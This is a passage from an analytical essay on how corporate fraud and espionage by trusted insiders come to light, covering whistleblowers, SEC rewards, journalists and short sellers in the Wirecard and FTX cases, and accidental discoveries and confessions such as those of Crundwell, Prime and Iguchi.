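The evidence on what happens to employees who report fraud comes from a small number of people. Dyck and colleagues examined 27 cases in which an employee had exposed a fraud at a large company. In 37 per cent of them, which works out at 10 cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. (The figure is 45 per cent in the paper's introduction but 37 in its detailed analysis.) Of the 17 who were named, 82 per cent, which works out at 14 people, said that they had been dismissed, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties altered significantly.

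Some of these employees' troubles may have begun before they spoke up. Lawsuits for wrongful dismissal feature in 29 per cent of the cases with a named employee, and the economists could not tell whether the company had punished the employee for complaining internally or the employee had already lost the job and wanted revenge. But the sample includes only people who decided to speak, and those who expected to suffer most probably kept quiet, so the typical harm from reporting may be greater than these cases suggest.

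The penalties can also continue after whistleblowers leave the job. Many said they had to change industry, and some moved to another town to escape harassment. James Bingham exposed problems at the copier company Xerox, and his lawyer said he would never work in corporate America again. Shultz left Theranos voluntarily, but his family later spent more than $400,000 on lawyers when the company pursued him for talking to the press.

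Auditors, who are supposed to report problems, also suffer when they do. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within the year or shortly afterwards. When someone else exposed the fraud, 14 to 15 per cent of auditors lost the client, compared with a normal rate of 5 per cent at large companies. The auditors who exposed fraud did not win significantly more new clients to make up for the loss.

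The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also gave corporate whistleblowers more legal protection, but the economists found no evidence that it led more employees to come forward. Employees may be unwilling to risk their salaries for a legal remedy that arrives years after they are fired.

### Rewards

A reward can help make up for what people lose by reporting fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. This matters mostly in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as health care. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

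They tested two other explanations for the gap. Employees in health care might speak up because they care more about harm to the public, but employees in regulated industries generally were no more likely to come forward. Health care companies might also have fewer layers of management, which would let more employees see what executives do. Companies with fewer layers did have more employee whistleblowers, but the difference between health care and other industries remained about as large after accounting for this.

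The gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The published percentages imply that there were only about 20 frauds in health care and that employees exposed seven to nine of them. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from about a fifth to three fifths. Health care may also differ in ways the economists did not measure.

Three whistleblowers in the sample received rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but waited between five and ten years for them. Outside the reward laws, information about fraud was hard to sell. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried betting against its shares until he realised that this broke insider trading rules. He then approached a short seller, who did not pay him, and a newspaper, which refused to. He did get a small consulting contract from a lawyer who represented shareholders.

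Since 2010 the SEC has had its own reward programme, which pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected when their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Offenders' penalties finance the fund that pays the rewards, so victims do not pay for them. The annual totals come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026), which also gives the number of enforcement actions.

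| Year to 30 September | Total awards | People rewarded | Average per person | Enforcement actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Over $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million | 583 |
| 2025 | Over $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million | 456 |
| 2026 | Over $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million | 348 |

A single large case can change these totals a lot. In 2024, two people shared about $98 million, more than a third of the year's awards. Total awards more than doubled in 2026, but Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, sees signs that the agency has become stingier.

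Awards also lag behind enforcement, because the SEC pays them only after it has won a case and collected the money. They could well fall again. According to Legal 500, the agency obtained orders for only $1.1 billion in 2026, compared with an adjusted total of $2.7 billion the year before. (The unadjusted total for 2025 was $17.9 billion, which included the judgment in a long-running case about an $8 billion Ponzi scheme.)

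The SEC reduces awards for whistleblowers who wait too long to report, and for those who took part in the misconduct or profited from it. In 2025 it did so eight times for the first reason and four times for the second. It can also raise an award when the whistleblower first used the company's own reporting system. Accomplices often have the best evidence, which is a reason to pay them even if doing so may seem distasteful. Someone in Whitworth's position might be more willing to give a name if he could expect a smaller reward instead of none, although immunity from prosecution would surely have mattered more to him.

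### Do rewards invite false reports?

One objection to paying for tips is that it will produce false accusations. A report takes a few minutes to write, and the reward can be millions of dollars. If a baseless tip had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of earning $1 million, it would be worth $100 on average to the sender. False accusations can harm innocent people and take up investigators' time.

Dyck and colleagues checked whether rewards encouraged employees in health care to make things up. If so, frivolous suits, which the researchers had dropped from their sample, should have made up a larger share of shareholder lawsuits there than in other industries. The share was smaller. This is reassuring about the accusations that turned into shareholder lawsuits, but it doesn't show how many false claims employees made to the government, since officials could have rejected those before any shareholder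 heard of them.

The SEC's figures give a closer measure of the burden. The agency received about 27,000 tips in 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Even so, spending ten minutes on each of the 12,000 would take 2,000 hours, or roughly one employee's working year.

The SEC can permanently exclude anyone who makes three frivolous claims for an award, and it excluded five people in 2025. It also refused awards to 275 people, almost six times as many as it rewarded. Many of those refusals had nothing to do with false reports, because the SEC also turns down a claim if, for example, its investigators never used the information or the person came forward only after the agency had asked about the matter. The number of refusals therefore doesn't measure how many tips were dishonest, but it does show that an accusation alone is far from enough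 to get paid.

AI could change this by making it easier to write a plausible report. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports that whistleblower lawyers say AI is causing a surge of tips, some of which may lead to "compelling" cases. But the SEC's annual total was about 26,000 tips as of September 2026, slightly lower than the year before. That total could hide a rise in tips from everyone else if the two prolific senders sent fewer in 2026.

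On this evidence, the objection is a good reason to screen tips well but little reason to stop paying for good ones. The greater danger is probably that a true report gets lost or dismissed among the weak ones. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, repeatedly warned the SEC about Madoff years before the scheme ran out of money, but the agency failed to act on his warnings.

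## Journalists, short sellers and rivals

Markopolos started looking into Madoff because his employer, a competing investment firm, wanted to copy Madoff's returns. He would lose nothing if Madoff was a fraud, while Madoff's staff and investors would lose a great deal.

Insiders usually know more than outsiders, but their bonuses, jobs and reputations often depend on the star being genuine. Some outsiders benefit from finding fault. Short sellers, who sell borrowed shares, gain when the price falls. Journalists get a story, and rivals can stop losing business to a competitor whose results are invented.

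Journalists seem to gain only modestly from exposing a fraud. Dyck and colleagues followed the careers of 17 journalists who had done so, and of 154 others in similar posts at the same publications. After three years, 24 per cent of the first group had moved to a better job, against 22 per cent of the second. The gap was larger for moves to a worse job, which 6 per cent of the first group and 26 per cent of the second had made. These figures are rough, since 6 per cent of 17 is one person, but the journalists seem to have fared far better than employees who spoke up.

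### Wirecard

Wirecard, the German payments company, joined the DAX index of Germany's 30 leading shares in September 2018. Dan McCrum, one of the Financial Times reporters who investigated the company, gives a timeline of its rise and collapse in *Wirecard* (McCrum, 2020).

Outsiders had doubted Wirecard for ten years by then. The head of a shareholder association attacked its accounts in 2008. In 2015 the Financial Times ran a series of blog posts on an apparent €250 million hole in the balance sheet, and a research firm reported that the Asian operations were far smaller than Wirecard claimed. In 2016 anonymous short sellers published a dossier alleging money laundering. The auditor EY still approved the accounts in 2017, and the share price more than doubled that year.

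Wirecard could dismiss such critics by pointing to their motives, since anyone who profits from finding fault also has a reason to invent it. This defence had some basis, as the German authorities prosecuted two men over the 2008 attack for not disclosing their own positions in Wirecard's shares.

The evidence that eventually mattered came from inside Wirecard. In March 2018 the company's lawyers in Singapore began investigating three members of the finance team after a colleague reported a plan for "round tripping", in which a company sends its own money out through third parties so that it comes back looking like income. According to the NZ Herald, senior executives stonewalled the inquiry and forced out one of the lawyers, Pav Gill, whose mother then contacted the Financial Times. McCrum first had to win her trust, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

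The newspaper published its first article about Singapore on 30 January 2019. The share price fell from €167 that morning to €99 on 15 February. Over roughly the same two weeks, the proportion of Wirecard's shares on loan, a rough measure of short selling, rose from 3.5 to 12.8 per cent.

The German markets regulator, BaFin, responded on 18 February by banning investors from opening or increasing short positions in Wirecard for two months. BaFin's *General Administrative Act of the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority* (2019) justified the ban by citing the company's importance to the economy, the earlier "short attacks" and the danger that falling prices would damage confidence in German markets. It did not consider whether the allegations were true. The ban was Germany's first on a single share, and some members of parliament later said that it was an implicit endorsement of the company.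 Short sellers lost $450 million on paper within two days, according to Celarier's *Ban on Wirecard Short Sales Cost Short Sellers $450 Million* (2019).

In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint concerning McCrum, his colleague Stefania Palma and others, around a dozen people in total according to Reuters. Bloomberg's *Wirecard Regulator Pursued Critics After a Probe Found Nothing* (2021) describes an earlier review by the Frankfurt exchange's surveillance unit, which covered more than half of the trading and found no clear evidence of manipulation. BaFin had access to more trading data than the exchange, so the review alone does not prove that the complaint was baseless.

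Meanwhile the reporters found that outside partners handled half of Wirecard's business, and that three of these partners accounted for most of its worldwide profits. When they went to the address of one partner in the Philippines, they found the home of a retired seaman, who was puzzled to hear that it was the address of an international payments company. Yet investors returned, and by October 2019 the share price had recovered to about €140, according to *Wirecard's suspect accounting practices revealed* (McCrum, 2019). Anyone who had sold short at €99 and closed the position then would have lost 41 per cent, eight months before the company collapsed, so even a short seller who is right needs enough money to wait until other investors agree.

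The October article included internal documents indicating that Wirecard had inflated profits in Dubai and Dublin and that some customers it had listed for EY did not exist. Wirecard said the documents were fake, but under pressure from investors it hired another accounting firm, KPMG, for a special audit that it expected to clear its name. It also hoped to merge with Deutsche Bank, which might have let it hide the missing money in a much larger balance sheet. The NZ Herald reports that serious preparations for the merger could not start without KPMG's approval.

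KPMG reported on 28 April 2020 that it could not verify most of Wirecard's profits for 2016 to 2018. The Finanser's *Wirecard versus The Financial Times* (2020) adds that KPMG never received the original bank records for €1 billion of payments, and that Wirecard's managers would not sign a declaration that they had disclosed everything relevant. These findings did not prove fraud, but they made the next audit much harder to pass. In March EY had received papers, apparently from a trustee in the Philippines, as evidence of the €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold there. On 16 June the two banks supposedly holding the money disowned the papers. Wirecard announced two days later that the money was missing, and on 25 June said it would file for insolvency.

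BaFin notified prosecutors about the false papers only on 18 June, after EY had told it about them. ESMA (2020), the EU's markets authority, found that BaFin's accounting team had been unaware of relevant press articles, even some that had sent the share price down sharply. The private panel that examined German company accounts had also failed to select Wirecard between 2016 and 2018, despite the allegations in the international press. ESMA acknowledged that it could not fully rule out hindsight bias. But BaFin's market abuse team was studying the same press coverage for signs of manipulation by the critics, so the information was available within BaFin.

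In September 2020 the Munich prosecutors dropped the case against the two reporters. According to MarketBeat (2020), they called the reporting "fundamentally accurate" and found no evidence that the reporters had passed on inside information.

Under the initial-force rule, a tip probably triggered the exposure, since the 2019 articles relied on Gill's evidence. The earlier blog posts and short sellers' reports were largely right but did not trigger it. A researcher who dated the trigger to 2015 would credit the newspaper instead.

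### FTX

Investors valued the cryptocurrency exchange FTX at $32 billion in January 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the most admired young executives in the industry. He also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm that was supposed to be separate from FTX. FTX went bankrupt nine days after an article about Alameda appeared.

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk described a leaked Alameda balance sheet. It listed $14.6 billion of assets and about $8 billion of liabilities. But about $5.8 billion of the assets consisted of FTT, a digital token that FTX itself had issued, including tokens pledged as collateral. That was more than the market value of all the FTT then in public circulation, so Alameda could never have sold its holding at the stated price. Without the tokens, Alameda had

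$14.6 billion − $5.8 billion = $8.8 billion

to cover debts of $8 billion, and much of the remainder was in other thinly traded tokens.

The article did not allege theft, but a rival, Changpeng Zhao, turned it into a crisis. He ran Binance, a larger exchange that had once invested in FTX and had received FTT when it sold its stake. On 6 November he announced that Binance would sell its remaining FTT, and customers withdrew about $6 billion from FTX in three days. FTX then stopped paying withdrawals. Binance offered to buy it but withdrew the offer a day later, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. It could not pay its customers because Alameda had been using their deposits, and about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

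The run would have been harmless if FTX had kept its customers' money, as it claimed to do. So this was also a cash crisis, but a document and a rival started it, whereas Madoff's clients withdrew for their own reasons. CoinDesk did not name its source, so an insider may deserve the credit under a strict reading of the rule.

CoinDesk also had some interest in the outcome. Its owner, Digital Currency Group, owned the crypto lender Genesis, which had money at FTX and went bankrupt in January 2023. The story hurt the reporters' parent company, and they could publish it because the owner did not control what the newsroom printed.

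### Yasuo Hamanaka

Outsiders can sometimes detect misconduct on a trading desk through its effect on the market. Yasuo Hamanaka was the chief copper trader at Sumitomo, a Japanese trading house, and dealers called him "Mr Copper". He had been hiding losses since the 1980s, and he tried to recover them by buying enormous amounts of copper and copper futures to keep the price up.

Hamanaka's rivals had two kinds of evidence. In 1991 he asked David Threlkeld, a metals dealer, to confirm trades that had never taken place. Threlkeld reported this to the London Metal Exchange, but Hamanaka kept his job for another five years. The second kind of evidence was that copper for immediate delivery repeatedly cost more than copper for later delivery. This normally means that the metal is scarce, but other dealers could see no shortage. They complained, and some bet against him. As with Wirecard, though,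 complaints from dealers who were losing money to Hamanaka were easy to put down to self-interest.

By the end of 1995 American and British regulators were asking Sumitomo about possible manipulation, and the company began investigating its own copper trading. In the spring of 1996 its staff found a bank statement for a transaction that they could not match to their records. Sumitomo moved Hamanaka to another post in May. He confessed in early June, and on 13 June the company announced a loss of $1.8 billion. The loss grew to about $2.6 billion because the price of copper collapsed once other traders knew that Sumitomo would have to sell.

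The first hard evidence came from a record check, which found the unmatched statement. But Sumitomo's staff were looking at copper because regulators had asked about it, and the regulators had asked because of what other dealers could see in the market. The trigger is therefore best described as an outsider's investigation, although the regulators were looking for manipulation and did not know about the hidden losses.

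### How often the press comes first

Weighting each case by its fines and settlements raises the media's share of Dyck and colleagues' 152 external cases from 13 to 24 per cent. The economists capped the largest amounts, because Enron at $7.4 billion and the travel and property company Cendant at $9.7 billion would otherwise have swamped the rest. With the cap, the media's cases cost about $146 million on average and all 152 cost about $81 million, so the media's share rises by a factor of 1.8:

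13.2% × 1.8 ≈ 24%.

The companies the media exposed were also larger, with median assets of $11.4 billion, against $4.3 billion for all external cases. The natural explanation is that a fraud at a famous company makes a better story, but publicity may also increase what a company has to pay, which would account for part of the rise.

The other main measurement is Miller's *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (2006). He searched nearly 8,000 publications for articles alleging any of 263 accounting frauds, all confirmed by the SEC between 1987 and 2002, before the company or the SEC had announced anything. He found such articles in 75 cases, or 29 per cent, according to CJR's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007). Most of them repeated what analysts had written or lawsuits had alleged. Reporters had produced the information themselves in only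 a little over 10 per cent of all the cases.

Share prices fell by 12.6 per cent on average when the press published new information, but hardly moved when it repeated allegations that were already public.

The 20 cases that Dyck and colleagues credit to the media are 9 per cent of their full sample of 216, close to Miller's 10 per cent. The agreement is somewhat surprising, since companies in SEC cases are typically much smaller than those in the Dyck sample. But the two studies counted different things. Miller asked whether an article came before the official announcement, and such an article may not have caused the exposure. CJR also cites an SEC official who said in the early 1990s that about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press. If so, a sample of SEC cases would overrepresent frauds first raised by journalists, and the press's share of all frauds would be lower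 than its share of that sample.

### Finding the hidden short sellers

Short sellers seldom announce that they have exposed a fraud, because companies may cut them off from information or sue them, and regulators may investigate them for spreading false rumours. Dyck and colleagues therefore looked for signs of their activity in the trading data, using the three-standard-deviation test that reclassified 3Com.

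Suppose that investors normally sell 2 per cent of a company's shares short, and that the monthly figure has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The threshold is then

2% + 3 × 0.5% = 3.5%.

Seven of the 17 cases that the test attributed to short sellers came from other outsiders: three from analysts, two from the media and two from clients or competitors.

Heavy short selling suggests that somebody expected bad news, but not necessarily that they revealed it. Short sellers may be following a rumour or an article, as many did at Wirecard in February 2019. If a researcher dated the Wirecard exposure a month too late, the test could attribute the Financial Times's story to short sellers. The test can also miss a short seller who publishes a damning report but holds only a small position.

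Clients and competitors were the first to expose the misconduct in only 7 of the 152 cases, or 5 per cent. Rivals may well have played a larger part, since they can secretly talk to a reporter or bet against the shares, and the case would then be counted under another heading.

### Do reporters only relay what insiders tell them?

Wirecard and Theranos support this objection, and CoinDesk could not have written its article without the leaked balance sheet. Miller's figures don't refute it, because his category of original reporting includes articles based on non-public sources, such as an employee with documents. The published shares of cases credited to the press are therefore upper limits on the share that journalists discover without inside help.

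Some discoveries did come from public information. In the mid-1990s Herb Greenberg, a columnist at the San Francisco Chronicle, noticed an advertisement for specialised computer equipment at liquidation prices. He rang the number and reached a Silicon Valley company that was closing down a line of business while telling the public that it was doing well. In 2006 and 2007 the Wall Street Journal ran a series on companies that had backdated their executives' stock options to days when the share price was lower. The series was based on a study by Erik Lie, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, who had found the practice at a significant number of firms (University of Iowa, 2021).

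Even when an insider supplied the evidence, the press did more than pass it on. Gill and his colleagues had already reported their findings to people with the power to act, and the inquiry came to nothing. The Financial Times visited the supposed partners, paid for lawyers and risked enormous libel damages. A company has less power over a newspaper than over its own staff. In 2001, three Enron executives flew to New York to try to talk Fortune's editors out of publishing a sceptical article about the company, and Kenneth Lay telephoned the managing editor, but the magazine published it. Talking Biz News' *Harvard prof* reports that Miller found no evidence that advertising revenue influenced which companies the press covered.

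So the objection is right about who often notices first. An organisation therefore cannot count on the press as a separate safeguard, because the press will often learn nothing unless an insider is willing to leak.

### Small frauds and spies

Miller found that the press favours companies that interest many readers and frauds that are cheap to investigate. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, daily newspapers exposed 11 cases, ten of them in the Wall Street Journal or the New York Times. Trade publications also cover companies of narrower interest, and four of the media's 20 cases came from titles such as Cancer Letter and Inside Radio. But a bookkeeper who takes $100,000 from a family business will rarely interest a reporter, and nobody can sell the business's shares short.

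Outsiders have even less evidence to work from in espionage. An intelligence agency publishes no accounts and has no share price, and the law may punish employees who show its files to a journalist. Hamanaka's trading had a visible effect on a market, but a spy's work does not. Anthony Blunt, an art historian who had spied for the Soviet Union while working for MI5, the British security service, confessed to MI5 in 1964 in return for immunity. Andrew Boyle's book *The Climate of Treason* described him under a false name in 1979, and Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, identified him to Parliament that November. Blunt is sometimes cited as a spy whom a writer exposed, but Boyle's book led to the public announcement, 15 years after the discovery.

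## Accident and confession

Journalists and short sellers go after people they already suspect, but nobody suspected Rita Crundwell, Christopher Boyce or Geoffrey Prime until a chance event exposed them. Toshihide Iguchi confessed to losses that his bank had not noticed. Such discoveries are rare (in the fraud examiners' survey, 4 per cent of cases came to light by accident and 1 per cent by confession), but some of the misconduct had gone on for a very long time.

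| Offender | Time undetected | Harm | Reviews passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crundwell, comptroller of Dixon, Illinois | Almost 21 years, from December 1990 to October 2011 | $53.7 million, or about $3,400 for each resident | Audits of the city's accounts |
| Boyce, clerk at a satellite maker | Under two years, from 1975 to January 1977 | Secrets of US spy satellites | Background investigation for his clearance |
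| Prime, translator at a British intelligence agency | Over 14 years, from January 1968 to April 1982 | Secrets of British and US signals intelligence | Vetting reviews in 1968, 1973, 1974 and 1976 |
| Iguchi, bond trader at Daiwa Bank | About 11 years, from 1984 to July 1995 | $1.1 billion | Bank examinations, including those of 1992 and 1993 |

### The bank statement in Dixon

Crundwell started working for Dixon's finance department while still in high school. As comptroller from 1983, she handled all the city's money. According to *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois), she opened a secret account in the city's name on 18 December 1990. She called it RSCDA, the initials of a sewer fund that did not exist. She moved city money into it through a genuine account and spent most of it on herself and her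 horse-breeding business. She made up 159 invoices from the State of Illinois to mislead the auditors. In budget meetings, she blamed the city's lack of money on the economy and late state payments.

The bank's monthly statements could have exposed her, so she collected the city's mail herself. When she was away, a relative or another employee set her letters aside, including those statements.

Shaw Local (2012) reports that she took about four months off a year to run the horse business and travel to shows. Her absences did not expose her because she still controlled what her stand-in saw. According to a case study from Auburn University, she normally told the city clerk, Kathe Swanson, which account statements to request from the bank. In October 2011 Swanson was in a hurry and asked for statements for every account in the city's name. One was for an account Swanson had never heard of,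 which had received $785,000 in September alone.

Swanson showed the statement to the mayor, James Burke, who went to the FBI. Shaw Local's *Dixon mayor, clerk endured 6 months of silence* (2012) describes how the two then had to work alongside Crundwell for months without letting her notice anything. She kept stealing, and an affidavit by the FBI agent Patrick Garry (2012) in *United States of America v. Rita A. Crundwell* implies that about $2.8 million more reached the secret account between October and the following March. Garry also traced $30.2 million that had passed through the account since July 2006, of which Crundwell had spent only about $154,000, or half of one per cent, on city business.

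Swanson had in effect done a record check by comparing the accounts Crundwell told people about with those the bank held. Anyone with authority over the city's finances could have done the same in any month since 1990. The city later sued its outside auditors for missing the theft, as ABA Journal's *Illinois Town Whose Comptroller Is Accused of Embezzling $53M Blames Auditors* reports.

### Two spies whom the police arrested for something else

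Boyce worked in California for TRW, which built satellites for the CIA. In his early twenties he had access to a vault of coded communications, and from 1975 he copied secrets there. His childhood friend Andrew Daulton Lee, a drug dealer, sold them at the Soviet embassy in Mexico City. On 6 January 1977 Mexican police arrested Lee outside the embassy on suspicion of involvement in the killing of a police officer. They found film of secret documents on him, and under questioning he named Boyce. The FBI arrested Boyce ten days later, when he had already left TRW to go back to college.

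Prime offered his services to Soviet intelligence in Berlin in January 1968, while serving in the Royal Air Force. That September he joined Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British agency that intercepts foreign communications, as a Russian translator. He resigned in 1977, but in 1980 he brought his Soviet contacts in Vienna photographs and notes from his last period at GCHQ.

In April 1982 police charged Geoffrey Prime with indecently assaulting young girls. While he was in custody, his wife told them that she thought he might also have been a spy. They searched his home and found espionage equipment, and he eventually confessed. The arrest prompted her to speak, although a survey might record the case as a tip from a relative. When a member of parliament suggested that Prime would never have been detected if he had not committed another offence, Thatcher replied in *Security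 (Geoffrey Prime)* that this was "factually correct".

Boyce was a junior clerk and Prime rose only one grade at GCHQ, so neither was a high performer. Their cases provide evidence about how trusted people escape notice, but little about how good results protect an offender.

### How much of this was chance

Swanson's request was an accident, but the chance of some such accident was fairly high over two decades. Suppose a stand-in requested the statements in four months of each year, with a 1 in 50 chance each time of asking for every account. Over 21 years, or 84 such months, the chance that Crundwell would stay hidden is

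0.98⁸⁴ ≈ 0.18.

On these invented figures, discovery was likely eventually, but it took an average of more than 12 years. If the city had required someone other than the comptroller to ask the bank for a full list of accounts every year, discovery would have taken at most one year.

The arrest of Boyce's courier, Lee, depended more on luck. Nobody in the United States could have arranged it, and a more careful courier might have lasted much longer. But Lee took a risk each time he went to a building that the police were guarding, and his drug dealing gave them other reasons to notice him. TRW and the government had an earlier opportunity when Boyce was investigated for his clearance. He later told a Senate subcommittee that the investigators had not spoken to any of his friends, who knew how he felt about the government.

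Prime's reviewers had a similar opportunity. Hansard (1983) contains the government's summary of the Security Commission's inquiry. Prime had confessed to his first wife in 1973 that he was a spy, and she told a close friend, Miss Barsby. Prime then named Barsby as a referee for his vetting, and she told the investigator that she had no reason to doubt him. The investigators never interviewed the wife.

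In November 1972 Prime had also consulted a psychiatrist, whose report cast doubt on his stability. Staff rules required him to tell GCHQ about the visit, and GCHQ had no other way of finding out. The commission concluded that the reviewers had followed the procedures. If so, the procedures were weak, because they relied on the person under review to choose the witnesses and disclose awkward facts. The commission recommended interviewing people whom the applicant had not named and, with consent, checking medical records. Either measure might have raised doubts about Prime, though his first wife could have lied as Barsby did.

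The commission called the polygraph the only measure that would "with any confidence" have protected GCHQ from Prime. That confidence looks misplaced, because Ana Montes passed a polygraph while spying for Cuba. The test might still have deterred Prime from applying.

### Compulsory leave and job rotation

Dixon's discovery depended on somebody else doing the job for a while, which any organisation can arrange. US bank supervisors have recommended this for decades. In December 1996, after what it called "significant trading losses caused by illegal activities", the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) told banks to keep employees in sensitive posts away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, because most frauds need the offender's continual presence. The offender has to intercept a letter, roll a false trade forward or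 explain a discrepancy before anyone looks into it.

Crundwell's leave would not have met the Federal Reserve's conditions for an employee's absence. The bank must block the absent employee's remote access, colleagues must not carry out the employee's instructions and, most importantly, someone else must process the employee's daily work. Crundwell was away for far longer than two weeks, but her colleagues followed her instructions about the mail and the accounts. The scheme ended when Swanson did the job in her own way.

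In the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, organisations with job rotation or compulsory leave had a median loss of $65,000 and a median fraud duration of 8 months, compared with $128,000 and 12 months at those without. Only 27 per cent of the victims had such a policy. Among those with fewer than 100 employees, where one person often handles all the money, 8 per cent did.

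These figures do not prove that enforced leave causes smaller losses. The association compared organisations with and without one control at a time, and losses were lower with each of the 18 controls it studied, by 37 per cent on average. They were 50 per cent lower at organisations with a code of conduct, but a written code is unlikely to halve the amount people steal. Organisations that have a code are probably better run in other ways, and the same may be true of those that enforce leave. Size alone cannot explain the gap, since the median loss ranged only from $100,000 to $126,000 across the four size groups.

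A second problem comes from counting only frauds that somebody found. Suppose that organisations without compulsory leave discover three frauds, of $50,000, $128,000 and $500,000. The median is $128,000. Now suppose that a similar group of organisations introduces compulsory leave, which brings to light two further frauds, of $20,000 and $65,000, that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The five losses in order are

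$20,000, $50,000, $65,000, $128,000 and $500,000,

and the median is $65,000. The policy has reproduced the whole gap in the survey without making any of the original frauds smaller. In this example it is still useful, because it exposes two more offenders, but the fall in the median does not measure that benefit.

The survey also leaves out people who decided not to steal because they knew a colleague would soon be doing their job, so it could understate the value of leave as easily as exaggerate it. A better test would be to introduce compulsory leave at randomly chosen branches of a large bank and compare them with the rest.

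The case for leave therefore rests mainly on the mechanism and on episodes like Dixon's. The mechanism is strong for schemes that need daily upkeep but weak for espionage, because a spy who has copied a document has no ongoing scheme for a stand-in to discover.

### The letter from Toshihide Iguchi

More time away from work might well have exposed Iguchi, the head of US government bond trading at the New York branch of Daiwa, a Japanese bank. Time's *A Blown Billion* reports that he took few holidays, and only for several days at a time. The Federal Reserve's enforcement documents (1995) describe his written confession. He ran both the trading department and the custody department, which held bonds for the bank and its customers. When he lost money, he sold some of these bonds and falsified the records to hide that they were missing.

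A stand-in in the custody department might have had to deliver a bond that was no longer there, but it would have been simpler to ask the bank that held the bonds. According to The Independent, Iguchi's statement for July 1995 showed $4.6 billion of assets at Bankers Trust, an American bank. After he confessed, Daiwa asked Bankers Trust directly and learned that the real figure was $3.5 billion.

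Examiners had come close to catching Iguchi in November 1992 and November 1993, when they criticised the branch's controls, but he and other officials led them to believe that he no longer ran both departments. Los Angeles Times' *Greenspan Admits Missing Daiwa 'Clues'* reports that Federal Reserve staff prepared an enforcement action in 1993, when they learned that the branch had deceived them, but that the Fed dropped it after Daiwa promised to improve. The examiners had identified the weakness but did not go on to ask whether somebody was already exploiting it. Iguchi's own ExpertFile profile, *Toshihide Iguchi*, claims that he got through 179 audits and examinations, a figure that nobody seems to have checked.

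Toshihide Iguchi wrote to Daiwa's president in July 1995, and the bank maintained that this was how it first learned of the losses. No inquiry seems to have been close to catching him, so his confession counts as the trigger for the discovery. The need for money may have added to the pressure on him, because the owners of the bonds he had sold still expected their interest. At 7 per cent, the interest on $1.1 billion is $77 million a year, which he had to find a way to pay.

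### Why confessions are rare and late

Offenders who weigh up their options have little reason to confess early. Let C be the cost of confessing now, D the cost of being found out later, and q the chance that the misconduct ever comes out. Hiding looks better as long as

q × D < C, or q < C ÷ D.

If someone who confesses gets two years in prison and someone who is caught gets five, hiding carries the shorter expected sentence until the chance of being caught passes 40 per cent. If the punishment is the same either way, confessing makes sense only when being caught is certain.

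For a trader, q is low at the start, because a small loss is easy to hide and a lucky bet could wipe it out. It rises as the loss grows, so those who confess have usually lost hope of hiding or recovering it. Several of the best-known confessions came only when exposure was close. Madoff's money was nearly gone, Sumitomo was already examining Hamanaka's trades, and Kweku Adoboli, a trader at the Swiss bank UBS, admitted his losses in 2011 after colleagues had begun to question him. These confessions were hardly voluntary, and they revealed little that the organisation was not about to learn anyway.

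The fraud examiners' data fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence because the table includes only 16 confessions. A quarter of these, or four, involved losses of at least $4 million, while a quarter of the tips involved losses of at least $657,000.

Offenders can also misjudge what will happen if they confess. Iguchi expected Daiwa to protect him, according to The Japan Times' *Daiwa's rogue trader dreams of a return* (2000), but the bank handed him to prosecutors. He received four years in prison and $2.6 million in fines and restitution. Crundwell received 19 years and 7 months for stealing about a twentieth of what he lost. His confession can't be assumed to explain the whole difference, because she spent the money on herself and he used it to cover trading losses. Someone at another bank who was considering confessing would probably have noticed only that Iguchi went to prison.

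Even a full confession can fail to bring misconduct into the open, because the person who receives it may also want to hide the loss. The FDIC's *Regulators Terminate the U.S. Operations of Daiwa Bank, Ltd. Japan* (1995) reports several American regulators' findings that Daiwa's senior management knew of the losses by 24 July, concealed them for almost two months, and directed further transactions to avoid disclosing them. In court, Iguchi accused at least two senior managers of urging him to continue the cover-up, which the bank denied (Los Angeles Times, 1995). However, Daiwa had admitted ordering him to go on selling bonds, according to The Independent. The bank said that he might have fled or killed himself if everything had become public, and that nobody would then have learned what had happened.

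Daiwa finally reported the loss on 18 September. In November the regulators ordered it to close its American banking business, largely because of the concealment. An employee who confesses to a regulator as well as to the employer avoids the risk that the employer will hide the loss, but gives up the chance of a quiet settlement, which Iguchi apparently wanted.

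## What routine oversight saw, and when it worked

Daiwa's examiners came close to catching Iguchi but believed what he told them. Most trusted offenders went through similar checks many times, as managers appraised their work, auditors looked at their books and regulators asked them questions. Reviewing their results hardly ever exposed anyone. Comparing records produced many warnings, but people followed up very few.

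### How employers rated Leeson, Montes, Hanssen and Ames

Barings gave Leeson a bonus of £130,000 for 1993 and intended to pay him £450,000 for 1994, according to the Bank of England's inquiry. He had reported a profit of £28.5 million for 1994, a year in which his hidden loss grew by £185 million. In the summer of 1994 Barings sent internal auditors to Singapore, partly to find out whether he was breaking rules to make such profits. They saw that he controlled both trading and settlement, which let him override the bank's controls, and recommended separating the two jobs. They did not find account 88888, and Leeson still did both jobs when the bank collapsed.

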